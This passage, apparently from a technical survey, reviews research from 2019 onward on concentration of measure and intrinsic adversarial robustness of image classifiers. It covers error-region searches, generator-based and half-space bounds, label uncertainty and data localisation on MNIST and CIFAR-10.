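The ℓ2 regions on CIFAR-10 hardly grow. Gilmer and colleagues had earlier used a simpler type of region, all images on one side of a flat boundary. Compared with the neighbourhoods of those regions, the neighbourhoods of the unions of balls are about half as large on MNIST and about the same size on CIFAR-10.

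Using more boxes improves the fit to the training images but not always to new ones. With 75 boxes on CIFAR-10 at r = 16/255, the neighbourhood contained 19.8% of the training images and 28.8% of the test images. Mahloujifar and colleagues chose the number of boxes by the results on the test images. This makes the estimates too favourable, but probably only slightly, because they tried few values.

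They then compared the regions with three trained models, setting ε to each model's error rate so that the region covers roughly the same share of images as the model misclassifies. The last column gives the robust accuracy of a hypothetical classifier that errs exactly on the region.

| Images and radius | Trained model | Model's error | Model's robust accuracy | Share in the region | Robust accuracy for the region |
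|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ∞, 0.3 | Madry and co-workers | 1.2% | 89.3% | 1.4% | 91.7% |
| MNIST, ℓ2, 1.5 | Schott and co-workers | 1.0% | 80.0% | 1.1% | 97.9% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | Madry and co-workers | 12.7% | 47.0% | 14.2% | 70.8% |

The models' robust accuracy figures come from known attacks, which can miss adversarial examples, so the true values may be lower and the gaps wider. Later networks are more robust than these models.

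### Which way the bound points

For any region E with probability at least ε, h(ε, r) is at most P(E_r), regardless of how the region was found or whether a better one exists. A single region with a small neighbourhood can therefore refute the claim that concentration makes every classifier with a given error rate vulnerable. Supporting that claim would require showing that every region of the same probability has a large neighbourhood, and a search that fails to find a counterexample doesn't show this.

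In the published NeurIPS reviews of *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019), one reviewer pointed out that the experiments don't need the convergence theorem. Once the training images have fixed the region, the test images are a fresh sample, and ordinary statistics apply. A share of 18% measured on CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images has a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points. Mahloujifar and colleagues agreed, but replied that they had used the theory to guide their choice of families of regions. When they tried regions defined by neural networks, the results on training and test images differed widely.

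The 28.8% figure for CIFAR-10 shows that concentration permits a robust accuracy of 71% at r = 16/255, and the true limit may be higher. Another reviewer misread it as proof that a classifier with 6% error could never exceed 71%. Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, later found a region containing 5.2% of the images whose neighbourhood at this radius contains only 7.3%.

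The slides for Mahloujifar and colleagues' talk encourage the mistake by labelling the column of estimates "Lower Bound on Adversarial Risk", which would be correct only if the search had found the best possible region. The researchers also inferred from the small gap on MNIST, 89.3% against 91.7%, that the network of Madry and co-workers was close to the intrinsic limit. The data don't support this, because a better region would widen the gap. The second reviewer also doubted that any meaningful limit exists for MNIST under ℓ∞. Most of its pixels are nearly black or white, so a classifier can undo changes of up to about 0.5 by rounding every pixel.

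The 2019 search can land far from the optimum, as a test on a Gaussian distribution shows. In 784 dimensions, with ε = 5% and an ℓ∞ radius of 1, the true value of h is about 26%, but Prescott and colleagues report that the box search gave about 90%. The family of sets it searches includes one that comes very close to 26%, the outside of an enormous box with a single face cutting off the lowest 5% of one coordinate. The search misses this set because it fits its boxes tightly around clusters, and a Gaussian distribution has no clusters. Taking 90% as the true value would make the distribution seem far more concentrated than it is.

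### From an error region to a classifier

An error region with a small neighbourhood defines only a theoretical classifier, one that gives the true label to every image outside the region and a wrong label to every image inside it. Writing a program for this classifier requires knowing the true labels. Mahloujifar and colleagues say that finding such a classifier with a learning algorithm might be very difficult or even infeasible.

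The ℓ∞ regions also differ from the errors a trained network would be expected to make. They consist of images far from every dense cluster, so the hypothetical classifier makes all its mistakes on unusual images. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) addresses this by adding a condition on how uncertain the labels in the region must be.

Robustness, in the sense that a small change to an image must not change the classifier's answer, requires classes that are far enough apart as well as low concentration. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues describe a condition that combines both requirements and guarantees that a robust classifier exists, but they consider it generally intractable to check for real images. The gap on CIFAR-10 could therefore mean either that better training can produce much more robust classifiers or that something other than concentration prevents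 this.

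## 2020–2021: estimates from generative models and half-spaces

The 2019 search over boxes and balls could show that concentration does not rule out a robust classifier, but it gave no upper limit on how robust a classifier could be. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) derived an upper limit on this intrinsic robustness in *Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models* by treating images as the output of a neural network that receives Gaussian noise. In 2021, Prescott and colleagues raised the lower limit by searching over half-spaces, each of which contains all points on one side of a flat boundary.

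Both methods rely on the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. Under Euclidean distance, half-spaces have the smallest neighbourhoods of all sets with a given probability in the standard Gaussian distribution. The r-neighbourhood of a half-space of probability ε has probability Φ(Φ^(-1)(ε) + r), where Φ is the normal distribution function. For ε = 0.05 and r = 1, this is

Φ(Φ^(-1)(0.05) + 1) = Φ(−1.645 + 1) = Φ(−0.645) ≈ 0.26.

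A classifier that errs on 5% of such inputs therefore has a robust accuracy of at most 74%, in any dimension.

### One generator for each class

The 2018 theorem of Fawzi and colleagues assumed that a single smooth generator produces all images. If the classes look very different, the generator's output must change abruptly somewhere between them, so its Lipschitz constant L, the largest factor by which it stretches distances, is large. Zhang and colleagues trained a single generator on MNIST and estimated L at about 27. With that value, the 2018 bound gives no guarantee unless the Euclidean radius r exceeds about 18, but they were interested in radii up to 3.

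They therefore used a conditional generative model, which has a separate generator gᵢ for each class i. The model picks class i with probability pᵢ, draws a latent input z from a standard Gaussian and outputs the image gᵢ(z). Each generator only has to cover the variation within one class, so it can be smoother.

The proof also needs less than a Lipschitz constant for the whole latent space. It requires that, for all but a fraction δ of latent inputs z, moving z by any distance t up to some limit ρ moves the image by at most Lᵢt. Given any classifier, the argument then has three steps:

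1. Take the latent inputs that gᵢ turns into misclassified images. Their probability εᵢ is the classifier's error rate on class i.
2. Expand this set by r/Lᵢ. By the isoperimetric inequality, the expanded set has probability at least Φ(Φ^(-1)(εᵢ) + r/Lᵢ).
3. If r/Lᵢ is at most ρ, a latent move of that length changes the image by at most r, except for a fraction δ of latent inputs. All other images in the expanded set are within r of an error.

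Averaging over the classes gives a lower bound on the adversarial risk. If a classifier's error rate is at least ε in every class, and L is the largest of the Lᵢ, its robust accuracy is at most

1 + δ − Φ(Φ^(-1)(ε) + r/L).

Apart from δ, this is the one-line Gaussian example with r replaced by r/L. The number of pixels matters only through its effect on L.

### Estimating the stretch

Zhang and colleagues used two generative adversarial networks (GANs) in their experiments. A GAN learns to produce images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. An ACGAN produced handwritten digits from 100 latent variables. BigGAN, which has 120 latent variables, produced images in ten ImageNet classes that correspond to those of CIFAR-10. The researchers shrank these images to 32 pixels a side and called the dataset ImageNet10.

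Computing the Lipschitz constant of a deep network exactly is an open problem, so Zhang and colleagues estimated it by sampling. For each class, they drew 1,000 latent inputs and 2,000 random neighbours within ρ = 0.5 of each input. They recorded the largest stretch at each input and took the 99.9th percentile of these values, which corresponds to δ = 0.001. The estimates in their tables range from 7.8 to 11.0 for the digits and from 9.4 to 14.9 for the ImageNet classes.

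This procedure underestimates L because random neighbours rarely lie in the direction of greatest stretch. Suppose a generator with 100 latent variables stretches one direction by a factor of 20, and its output does not change along the others. At a typical latent input, the largest stretch measured among 2,000 random neighbours is only about 7.

An underestimate of L makes the limit on robustness too low, so the published figures aren't guaranteed upper limits. The possible error is small, though, because robust accuracy can't exceed ordinary accuracy. On ImageNet10 with ε = 15% and r = 3, the published limit is 80.0%. Doubling L would raise it to about 82.6%, and no value of L could raise it above 85%.

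### Trained models on the same images

To compare like with like, Zhang and colleagues trained classifiers on generated images and tested them on other images from the same generators. They used three defences:

- a certified defence, which optimises a provable bound on the damage an attacker can do;
- adversarial training, which trains the network on attacked images;
- TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that balances accuracy against robustness.

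The attack on each network followed the network's gradient in small steps within the budget. The table gives robust accuracy averaged over ten trials, with ε set to 1.5% for the digits and 15% for ImageNet10.

| Generated images | Classifier | No attack | r = 1 | r = 2 | r = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Certified defence | 88.3% | 74.0% | 51.1% | 23.5% |
| Digits | Adversarial training | 97.2% | 93.1% | 83.5% | 58.9% |
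| Digits | TRADES | 98.3% | 94.8% | 81.8% | 57.7% |
| Digits | Estimated upper limit | | 98.2% | 97.8% | 97.2% |
| ImageNet10 | Adversarial training | 82.1% | 67.8% | 47.1% | 23.4% |
| ImageNet10 | TRADES | 83.4% | 68.5% | 49.1% | 27.8% |
| ImageNet10 | Estimated upper limit | | 83.5% | 81.8% | 80.0% |

The limit barely falls as r grows, because even r = 3 is only about a fifth of L for ImageNet10. The isoperimetric inequality therefore expands the error region by only about a fifth of a standard deviation. The trained models lose most of their accuracy over the same range, and concentration in the latent space accounts for only a small part of that loss.

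The limits in the table match the formula for classifiers whose error rate is at least ε in every class. A classifier with the same overall error can be more robust if it makes all its mistakes in one or two classes, because one large error region expands less than several small ones with the same total probability. With ten equally common classes, the limit for overall error at r = 3 is about 97.9% for the digits, instead of 97.2%. The paper's formula for overall error puts all the mistakes in one class, which is impossible on ImageNet10, where each class contains 10% of the images and the error rate is 15%. Misclassifying all of one class and half of another gives a limit of about 84.3%, which slightly widens the gap to the trained models.

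### Attacks that stay among the generated images

The large gap could mean that training methods are poor or that the upper limit is too high. To find out which, Zhang and colleagues defined the in-distribution adversarial risk as the probability that, for a random image x of class i, some latent input z′ produces an image gᵢ(z′) that lies within r of x and that the classifier mislabels. This risk counts only altered images that the generator for the same class can produce, whereas an ordinary attack can add noise that no generator would produce.

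The in-distribution risk can't exceed the ordinary adversarial risk, because the attacker has fewer options. The lower bound from the isoperimetric argument also applies to the in-distribution risk, since the proof uses only altered images that come from the generator.

It also gives a lower limit on intrinsic robustness. Any classifier with error rate at least ε can be corrected on all images that the generators can't produce. This doesn't change its error rate, because a random image never falls outside the generators' range. An attacker can then succeed only with images the generators can produce. If images of different classes are always more than r apart, the corrected classifier's adversarial risk equals the original's in-distribution risk. Its robust accuracy is therefore one minus that risk, and intrinsic robustness is at least that high.

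To find in-distribution attacks, the researchers searched the latent space for a misclassified image close to x. They minimised the distance to x plus a penalty for correct classification, and tried five weights for the penalty. Only images within r of x counted as successful attacks.

All the trained models were much more robust to these attacks than to ordinary ones. On ImageNet10, their in-distribution robustness came close to the upper limit. The upper limit is therefore probably not much too high, and most of the models' weakness lies in images that the generators don't produce. The evidence is incomplete because the latent search is a hard optimisation problem and may miss attacks. The measured robustness could therefore be too high, so it isn't a guaranteed lower limit.

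### Does the limit describe photographs?

The limit holds for the generator's images, which may differ from real photographs. *Random Matrix Theory Proves that Deep Learning Representations of GAN-data Behave as Gaussian Mixtures* (2020) points out that GAN data are concentrated by design, because a GAN applies a series of Lipschitz operations to a Gaussian vector and such operations preserve concentration. Real photographs need not be concentrated, so the method partly assumes the concentration it is meant to measure.

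GAN images can also look realistic without matching the distribution of photographs. Ravuri and Vinyals (2019), in *Classification Accuracy Score for Conditional Generative Models*, trained a classifier on images from BigGAN-deep, a version of BigGAN, and tested it on real photographs. At 128×128 pixels, it labelled 40.6% of them correctly, compared with 68.8% for the same type of classifier trained on photographs. For some classes, the generator failed to capture the distribution of real images, even though it scored well on a common measure of image quality.

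The mismatch could make the limit too low or too high for photographs. The limit is too low if a generator produces too little variety, because a change of size r then covers more of the distance between its images. It is too high if the generator stretches parts of the latent space more than real variation requires.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the inevitability of adversarial examples claimed in 2018 does not apply to real image distributions. Their experiments compare the limits and the trained models fairly, but don't establish this conclusion, because both concern only generated images. *GREAT Score* (2023), a method that uses a generator to find a lower bound on a given classifier's robustness, explicitly limits its guarantee to the generator's distribution.

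### The best sets for Gaussian distributions

Prescott and colleagues raised the same objection to generator-based limits and worked with samples of real images instead. They replaced the boxes and balls used in 2019 with half-spaces. A half-space contains all points x with w·x + b ≤ 0, where the unit vector w gives the direction and b sets the threshold.

Their reason for this choice is a theorem about Gaussian distributions. Let the inputs have any mean and any covariance matrix Σ, which records the variance of each coordinate and how the coordinates vary together. For every ℓp distance with p ≥ 2, including ℓ∞, any set E of probability ε satisfies

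P(E_r) ≥ Φ(Φ^(-1)(ε) + r/‖Σ^(1/2)‖_p).

Multiplying a standard Gaussian vector by the matrix Σ^(1/2) gives a vector with covariance Σ, and ‖Σ^(1/2)‖_p is the largest factor by which the matrix can scale a vector's ℓp norm.

For the standard Gaussian distribution, this factor is 1 and the proof is short. When p ≥ 2, the ℓp distance between two points is at most their Euclidean distance, so the ℓp neighbourhood of E contains the Euclidean neighbourhood, and the usual isoperimetric inequality applies. A change of variables extends the result to other covariance matrices.

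Prescott and colleagues identified sets that attain the bound in two cases:

- *Standard Gaussian, p > 2:* a half-space that cuts off a single coordinate. The shortest way into it changes only that coordinate, so all ℓp distances to it agree.
- *Any covariance, p = 2:* a half-space whose direction w is the direction of greatest variance.

Under ℓ∞, how much a half-space grows depends strongly on its direction. With 784 standard Gaussian coordinates, ε = 0.05 and r = 1, a half-space defined by a threshold on one coordinate grows to 26%, while one defined by a threshold on the sum of all coordinates grows to almost 100%. This is because the attacker can shift every coordinate by 1, which moves the sum by 28 standard deviations.

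The paper leaves open whether any set attains the bound for other combinations of Σ and p. Under ℓ∞, a small change to the proof gives the exact answer for every Gaussian distribution. Moving the underlying standard Gaussian vector by Euclidean distance t changes coordinate j by at most σⱼt, where σⱼ is that coordinate's standard deviation. If σ is the largest σⱼ, then P(E_r) is at least Φ(Φ^(-1)(ε) + r/σ). A half-space defined by a threshold on the coordinate with standard deviation σ attains this bound.

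### Choosing a direction and a threshold

Images don't follow a Gaussian distribution, so the best half-space still has to come from a search. One advantage of half-spaces is that the distance to them has a simple formula. For a point x outside the half-space, the ℓp distance is

(w·x + b)/‖w‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

The r-neighbourhood of a half-space is another half-space with the same direction w and a threshold shifted by r‖w‖_q. A good direction therefore has a small ‖w‖_q and a wide spread of the data along w. For ℓ∞, q is 1 and ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of w.

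The algorithm looks for such a direction as follows:

1. Compute the principal components of the training images. These are perpendicular directions, ordered by how much the images vary along them.
2. Raise the entries of each component to various powers, keeping their signs, and rescale the result to length 1. Higher powers shift the weight towards the largest entries, so w moves from the component towards a single pixel.
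3. For each resulting w, choose b so that a fraction ε of the training images lies in the half-space.
4. Count the training images in its r-neighbourhood, and keep the half-space with the lowest count.

For example, suppose images have only two pixels and follow a Gaussian distribution, with standard deviation 3 along the direction (0.8, 0.6) and 1 across it. Let ε be 5% and the ℓ∞ radius be 1. The first principal component is (0.8, 0.6), and its half-space grows to 11.9%. Raising each entry to the fourth power and rescaling gives the direction (0.95, 0.30), whose half-space grows to 11.4%. A half-space that uses only the first pixel grows to 10.7%. The data vary less along that direction, but the attacker gains nothing by changing the second pixel.

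For Euclidean distance, ‖w‖₂ is always 1, so only the spread matters and the first principal component is the natural choice. The algorithm is not guaranteed to find the best half-space for a given dataset under any of the distances.

### A test with a known answer

Prescott and colleagues first tested the algorithm on 30,000 samples from a standard Gaussian distribution in 784 dimensions, with an ℓ∞ radius of 1. For ε = 0.5, the true value of the concentration function is 84.13%, and the algorithm's half-space grew to 84.18% on average. Every region the 2019 search found had a neighbourhood that covered the whole sample. For ε = 0.05, where the 2019 search was so far off, the half-space grew to 26.4%, close to the true value of 25.95%.

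The test shows that the search for a direction works, but it favours the new method because a half-space is the best possible set for this distribution. On other distributions, a differently shaped set might grow less than any half-space.

The algorithm also needs far fewer samples. On the Gaussian data, about 1,000 were enough to bring the estimate within one percentage point of the true value. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the estimates settled after several thousand images, roughly a tenth of what the 2019 search needed.

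Part of the reason is that half-spaces are simpler than unions of boxes. To guarantee an error of at most η, half-spaces need a sample of order n·ln n/η², while a union of T boxes or balls needs one about T·ln T times as large. These sample sizes are still impractically large. With 784 pixels and η = 0.01, the published bound for half-spaces only becomes meaningful above about 5.6 billion images, compared with 600 billion for ten boxes. As in 2019, a particular region can be judged on separate test images without this guarantee.

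### Results on image data

The researchers randomly split each image dataset in half five times. Each time, they used one half to choose a half-space and the other to measure it. The table compares the average results with those of the 2019 search under ℓ∞ distance.

| Images and assumed error ε | Radius r | Share in the half-space | Share in its neighbourhood | Neighbourhood in 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
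| MNIST, 1% | 0.3 | 1.3% | 1.8% | 7.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 5% | 0.2 | 5.3% | 6.8% | 14.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 5% | 8/255 | 5.2% | 6.3% | 18.1% |
| SVHN, 5% | 0.01 | 5.2% | 5.6% | 10.2% |

On CIFAR-10, the estimated lower limit on intrinsic robustness rose from about 82% to 93.7%. The true value can't exceed 95%, because the classifiers considered misclassify at least 5% of images. Apart from sampling error, a better search could therefore raise the estimate by at most 1.3 percentage points.

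A rough calculation shows why the half-space grows so little. A pixel value in CIFAR-10 has a standard deviation of about 0.25, so a change of 8/255 is an eighth of a standard deviation. If a pixel followed a Gaussian distribution with that spread, expanding a half-space that contained 5% of its values by 8/255 would increase its share to about 6.4%.

Prescott and colleagues conclude that concentration is not an important reason why existing classifiers are vulnerable on these datasets. They leave open whether a learning algorithm could find the robust classifier that their estimate allows.

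### Limits from above and below

Both methods estimate the intrinsic robustness 1 − h(ε, r). A single half-space gives a lower bound, as the 2019 regions did. The generator theorem applies to every error region, so it gives an upper bound.

The two limits can meet on a standard Gaussian distribution under Euclidean distance. If the generator returns its latent input unchanged, L = 1. For ε = 0.05 and r = 1, the theorem then gives an upper limit of 74%, and any half-space of probability 5% gives the same lower limit. If the only known value for L were 2, the upper limit would rise to 87%, leaving a gap. A gap would also appear if the search returned both tails of one coordinate instead of a half-space, because the lower limit would fall to 66%.

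The published lower and upper limits for images describe different quantities, so for MNIST the lower limit can exceed the upper one without contradiction. The half-space search gives a lower limit of about 98.2% for real digits, with an error rate of 1% and an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3. The generator gives an upper limit of 97.2% for generated digits, with an error rate of 1.5% and a Euclidean radius of 3.

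Comparing the two limits fairly requires using the same distribution, distance, radius and error rate for both. Running the half-space search on a generator's images under Euclidean distance would do this, since the search only needs samples. The upper limit would also have to cover classifiers that make most of their errors in a few classes, as a half-space may do, and the value of L used to compute it must not be an underestimate. Even then, the two limits would bound the intrinsic robustness of only the generated images.

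Neither method accounts for whether a trained classifier is likely to make the errors in a region. In the doctoral dissertation *From Characterizing Intrinsic Robustness to Adversarially Robust Machine Learning*, Zhang (2022) argued that inputs with uncertain labels may explain the vulnerability of the best defences better than concentration does.

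## Since 2021: whether concentration explains the errors of image classifiers

Zhang's argument about uncertain labels comes from *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, which he and David Evans posted in 2021. They objected that the searches behind earlier estimates of concentration, including their own, ignore the labels and accept any set of images as an error region. Randomly reassigning the labels of CIFAR-10 would not change the estimated limit on robustness, although no classifier could learn the new labels.

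A search without labels can also find errors that a trained classifier is unlikely to make. Zhang and Evans prove this for two equally common Gaussian classes with the same spread in every direction, where the true label depends on which centre is closer. Under Euclidean distance, the error region that grows least is a half-space at the end of one class farthest from the other, where inputs are easiest to classify.

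Suppose the two centres are four standard deviations apart. A half-space of probability 5% at the outer end grows to 10.9% when r is half a standard deviation. A more realistic classifier might have its boundary about 0.74 standard deviations to one side of the midpoint. It would also err on 5% of inputs, but its error region would grow to 14.1% for the same r.

### Images that people label differently

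To find out where classifiers really err, Zhang and Evans used CIFAR-10H, a dataset that records how a number of people labelled each of the 10,000 test images in CIFAR-10. They define the label uncertainty of an image as

1 − (share of people who chose the official label) + (largest share who chose any one other label).

The score is 0 if everyone chose the official label, 1 if another label was equally popular, and 2 if everyone chose the same other label. If 70% of people chose the official label "cat", 25% "dog" and 5% "deer", the score is 0.55. The label uncertainty of a region is the average score of its images.

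More than 80% of the test images score below 0.1, and about 2% score above 0.7. (The paper also counts some 400 images above 1.2, which can't be right, because 2% of the test set is only 200 images.)

Zhang and Evans trained networks with several architectures and examined them at regular intervals during training. As a network became more accurate, the average uncertainty of the images it misclassified rose. For the most robust networks of the time, this average was between 0.17 and 0.23, compared with less than 0.1 over all test images.

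Networks therefore err more often where people disagree, but disagreement can't explain most of their errors. If the average score is 0.23, at most 23% of the errors can have a score of 1 or more, so for at least 77% of the errors, the official label was also the one people chose most often.

Letting a network abstain on the most uncertain images improved its accuracy only slightly. Zhang and Evans tested this on a network that Carmon and co-workers had trained with extra data. When the network skipped the 2% of images with uncertainty scores above 0.7, its ordinary accuracy rose from 89.7% to 90.3% and its accuracy under attack rose from 59.5% to 60.4%. These figures imply that its accuracy under attack on the skipped images was only about 15%, but errors on those images accounted for less than 2 percentage points of its 40.5% error rate under attack.

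### Limits for uncertain error regions

Zhang and Evans then added label uncertainty to the search for the region that grows least:

minimise P(E_r) subject to P(E) ≥ ε and U(E) ≥ γ,

where U(E) is the label uncertainty of E. They set γ to 0.17, the low end of the range for robust networks. One minus the minimum is the intrinsic robustness of all classifiers that have an error rate of at least ε and whose errors are at least this uncertain.

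Their algorithm places balls one at a time, like the 2019 search for Euclidean distance, but discards any ball if the images it newly covers have an average uncertainty below γ. It usually places five or ten balls, which are cubes when the distance is ℓ∞.

Only the 10,000 test images have human label distributions, so Zhang and Evans used half of them to search and the other half to measure the result. The table gives the average robust accuracy over five runs for a hypothetical classifier that errs exactly on the region the search found, with ε set to 5%.

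| Distance | Radius r | Any region | Regions with uncertainty of at least 0.17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 4/255 | 93.9% | 92.6% |
| ℓ∞ | 8/255 | 92.4% | 91.0% |
| ℓ∞ | 16/255 | 87.9% | 83.8% |
| ℓ2 | 0.5 | 93.5% | 91.7% |
| ℓ2 | 1.0 | 92.2% | 87.8% |
| ℓ2 | 1.5 | 91.8% | 82.9% |

At the usual ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, the condition lowers the figure by only 1.4 points, and the result with the condition varied by about a point between runs. The effect is larger at an error rate of about 8%, where Zhang and Evans report 82% with the condition and 90% without it.

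They describe these figures as upper bounds on robustness, but the figures, like the 2019 estimates, are only lower bounds on the true limit. The search misses some good regions. At r = 16/255, it reached 87.9% without any condition on labels, while the half-space that Prescott and colleagues found for a similar error rate gives 92.7%. This gap of almost five points exceeds the effect of the label condition at the same radius.

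The algorithm is also stricter than necessary because it requires enough uncertainty in every ball, while the problem requires it only in the region as a whole. Some of the drop may therefore come from having fewer regions to choose from. Repeating the search with the uncertainty scores shuffled among the images would show how much.

The method also needs accurate human label distributions. The convergence theorem allows errors in these distributions to change the estimate as much as shifting γ by d/ε would, where d is the average error (the sum of the absolute errors over all labels). With ε = 5%, an average error of 0.01 can have the same effect as shifting γ by 0.2, which is more than the γ of 0.17 that Zhang and Evans used. They also tried to detect uncertain images from a network's own predictions, but these matched human disagreement poorly, so the method is hard to apply to datasets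 without human labels for each image.

### How much of the gap has closed

The best network that Zhang and Evans took from RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers, had a robust accuracy of 66% in 2021. The table compares it with the network from the 2019 study. Every row uses CIFAR-10 and an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, and the regions roughly match each network's error rate in size.

| Comparison | Network's error | Network's robust accuracy | Robust accuracy for the region | Gap |
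|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, any region | 12.7% | 47% | 71% | 24 points |
| 2021, any region | about 8% | 66% | 90% | 24 points |
| 2021, uncertain regions | about 8% | 66% | 82% | 16 points |

Trained networks gained 19 points in two years, which would have closed about four-fifths of the 2019 gap if the estimate had stayed at 71%. But the estimate also rose 19 points, because the new network made fewer errors and researchers had found better regions. Only the condition on labels makes the gap smaller.

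As in 2019, the true gaps may be wider, because attacks can miss adversarial examples and searches can miss better regions. But the gap has probably narrowed since, because the best score on a public ranking tends to rise over time.

The 2021 network classified about 92% of images correctly without an attack and 66% under attack, a loss of 26 points. A classifier with the same error rate that erred only on the best unrestricted region would lose 2 points. Concentration therefore forces a loss of at most about 2 points at this error rate, which supports the view that it is a minor cause of the network's loss.

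Among classifiers whose misclassified images have labels as uncertain as those real networks get wrong, the forced loss could reach 10 points. Concentration would then be a partial cause, together with ambiguous images. This second view depends on the constrained search having come close to the optimum, which nobody has shown. Even if the search did come close, the other 16 points would need a different explanation.

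### Data in a tiny volume

Other researchers have asked whether concentration is the right quantity to measure. In *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) studied how much of the input space each class of images fills. A class is localised if some set S contains all but a fraction δ of its probability and has volume at most C·exp(−an), for constants C and a. Pal and colleagues first called this property concentration, but renamed it in 2024 to avoid confusion with concentration of measure.

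A distribution can be both localised and concentrated. If the pixel values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1/2, the images fill only a fraction 2^(−n) of the cube, so the distribution is localised. Under Hamming distance, it is also exactly as concentrated as the uniform distribution on the whole cube.

Pal and colleagues proved that a classifier can be robust only if most inputs from at least one class lie in a set of small volume. Suppose that all inputs lie inside a ball of radius 1, at least r from its surface, and that the classifier's adversarial risk at Euclidean budget r, under the corrupted-input definition of success, is at most δ. Then for at least one class, a set of volume at most C·exp(−rn) contains all but a fraction δ of that class's inputs, where n is the input dimension and C is the volume of the region that the classifier assigns to that class.

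To see why, let S be the set of points from which no attack within the budget can leave A. S still fits inside A when expanded by r. The Brunn–Minkowski inequality bounds the volume of an expanded set from below, so S has at most (1 − r)ⁿ times the volume of A. For images with 3,072 pixel values and r = 0.01, S fills at most 4 × 10^(−14) of A. A robust classifier can exist only if almost all images of the class lie in S.

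Two classes could be localised in the same small set, so Pal and colleagues also require the classes to be separated. Each class k must have a set S_k that contains all but a fraction δ of its probability, and at most a fraction β of the class may lie within 2r of the other classes' sets. Under these conditions, some classifier has an adversarial risk of at most δ + β.

The classifier gives label k to every point within r of S_k, unless the point is also within r of another class's set. If an image in S_k is more than 2r from all the other sets, a change of at most r can't bring it within r of any of them, so its label stays the same. This proof uses only the separation between the sets, not their volume.

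### Why the 2018 theorems still hold

The bound in Shafahi and colleagues' theorem guarantees nothing at small radii for localised classes, because the probability density of these classes is too high.

Pal and colleagues illustrate this on a high-dimensional sphere. Half of the inputs belong to class 1, and their distances from a point P are uniformly distributed between 0 and 0.1. The class 2 inputs are spread evenly over the rest of the sphere. The density of class 1 is infinite at P, so the 2018 bound is vacuous.

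A flat boundary at distance 0.1 from P separates the classes, and an attacker with a budget of 0.01 can push only the outermost tenth of class 1 across it. Moving the boundary out to 0.11 would protect that tenth as well. This would misclassify almost none of class 2, because in high dimensions hardly any of it lies so close to P.

The theorems about error regions need a different explanation, because they depend on the concentration of the inputs and not on their density. If two classes each fill a small cube evenly and the cubes are far apart, a perfect classifier can be robust. But this localisation doesn't protect a classifier that errs on 1% of the inputs in one cube, because almost all the other inputs in that cube are still near errors.

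Pal and colleagues object that although people sometimes misread a digit, small changes to an image rarely fool them. This is a reason to doubt that images are strongly concentrated, but it doesn't contradict a theorem about strongly concentrated distributions.

### Are photographs localised?

Pal and colleagues infer that photographs are localised from the robustness of human vision. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested this by fitting boxes of volume exp(−λn) around image classes. They also fitted boxes around each whole dataset, using random samples of 35,000 images. The table compares the two values of λ for images 96 pixels a side, the largest size for which they estimated volumes.

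| Dataset | Average λ for one class | λ for the whole dataset |
|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 2.91 | 2.31 |
| Food-30 | 2.27 | 1.86 |
| ResynthDB | 2.70 | 2.46 |

By this measure, the images are strongly localised, but between 79% and 91% of λ is already present in the dataset as a whole. Most of the localisation therefore reflects how photographs differ from random noise, and doesn't help to tell one class from another. The rest still makes a class's box far smaller than the dataset's, but boxes of different classes could overlap, and their volumes don't show how far apart the classes are.

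These measurements also can't replace an estimate of concentration for larger images, because a volume doesn't determine how fast an error region grows.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues extended the theorem of Shafahi and colleagues to attacks that force a particular label. They proved that on the solid cube, if each label covers at least a fraction V of the volume, choosing the label adds at most about √(ln(1/V)/π) to the Euclidean distance. With 15 labels of equal volume, this bound is 0.93 for images of any size. In their experiments, the extra mean squared change shrank as images grew. This agreement is only weak evidence that concentration is responsible, because real images violate the theorem's density condition.

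### Classifiers that use localisation

In 2023, Pal and colleagues built a classifier for data that lie near several flat, low-dimensional subspaces, one for each class. It approximates an input by combining a few training images, then takes a vote among those images' labels. If it selects the same training images for an altered input, the label stays the same. The inputs for which it selects the same images form a polyhedron, which can extend much farther in some directions than in others.

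They compared the new classifier with randomised smoothing, a defence that adds noise to an input many times and takes the most common answer. The test used MNIST images scaled to length 1. They attacked the smoothed classifier using only changes inside the new classifier's polyhedra. At a Euclidean radius of about 0.4, the smoothed classifier did worse than guessing, while the new one kept its correct answers. The test favours the new classifier because it excludes every change that could fool that classifier.

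Pal, Vidal and Sulam (2024), in *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization*, studied attackers who can change a limited number of pixels by any amount. Their classifier, Box-NN, uses labelled boxes, each of which sets an interval for every pixel. It gives an image the label of the nearest box in Hamming distance, which is the number of pixels that fall outside the box's intervals.

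If the nearest box is at distance d₁ and the nearest box with a different label is at distance d₂, changing fewer than (d₂ − d₁)/2 pixels can't change the label, because each changed pixel alters each distance by at most 1. On MNIST, Box-NN provably labels at least half of the test images correctly after any 13 pixel changes, compared with 8 to 12 for earlier methods. On Fashion-MNIST the figure is 22, compared with 16. But some of the earlier methods do better when the attacker can change only a few pixels.

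These results are too small to settle whether images are concentrated. Even if the 784 pixels of MNIST were independent, the McDiarmid argument would only guarantee that a classifier with 10% error can be made to err on half the inputs by changing at most 47 pixels in each.

The matching theorem on localisation is also weak at this scale. By Talagrand's inequality, robustness to r pixel changes confines a class to a volume of at most C·exp(−r²/n), where C is at least 1. For r = 13, the class could still fill 81% of the cube. Pal and colleagues add that Box-NN is hard to train on more complicated images.

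### Data, architecture and training

Extra training data may explain part of the improvement since 2019. The network that Carmon and co-workers trained on such data was 12.5 points more robust than the 2019 study's network, although the two also differ in other ways.

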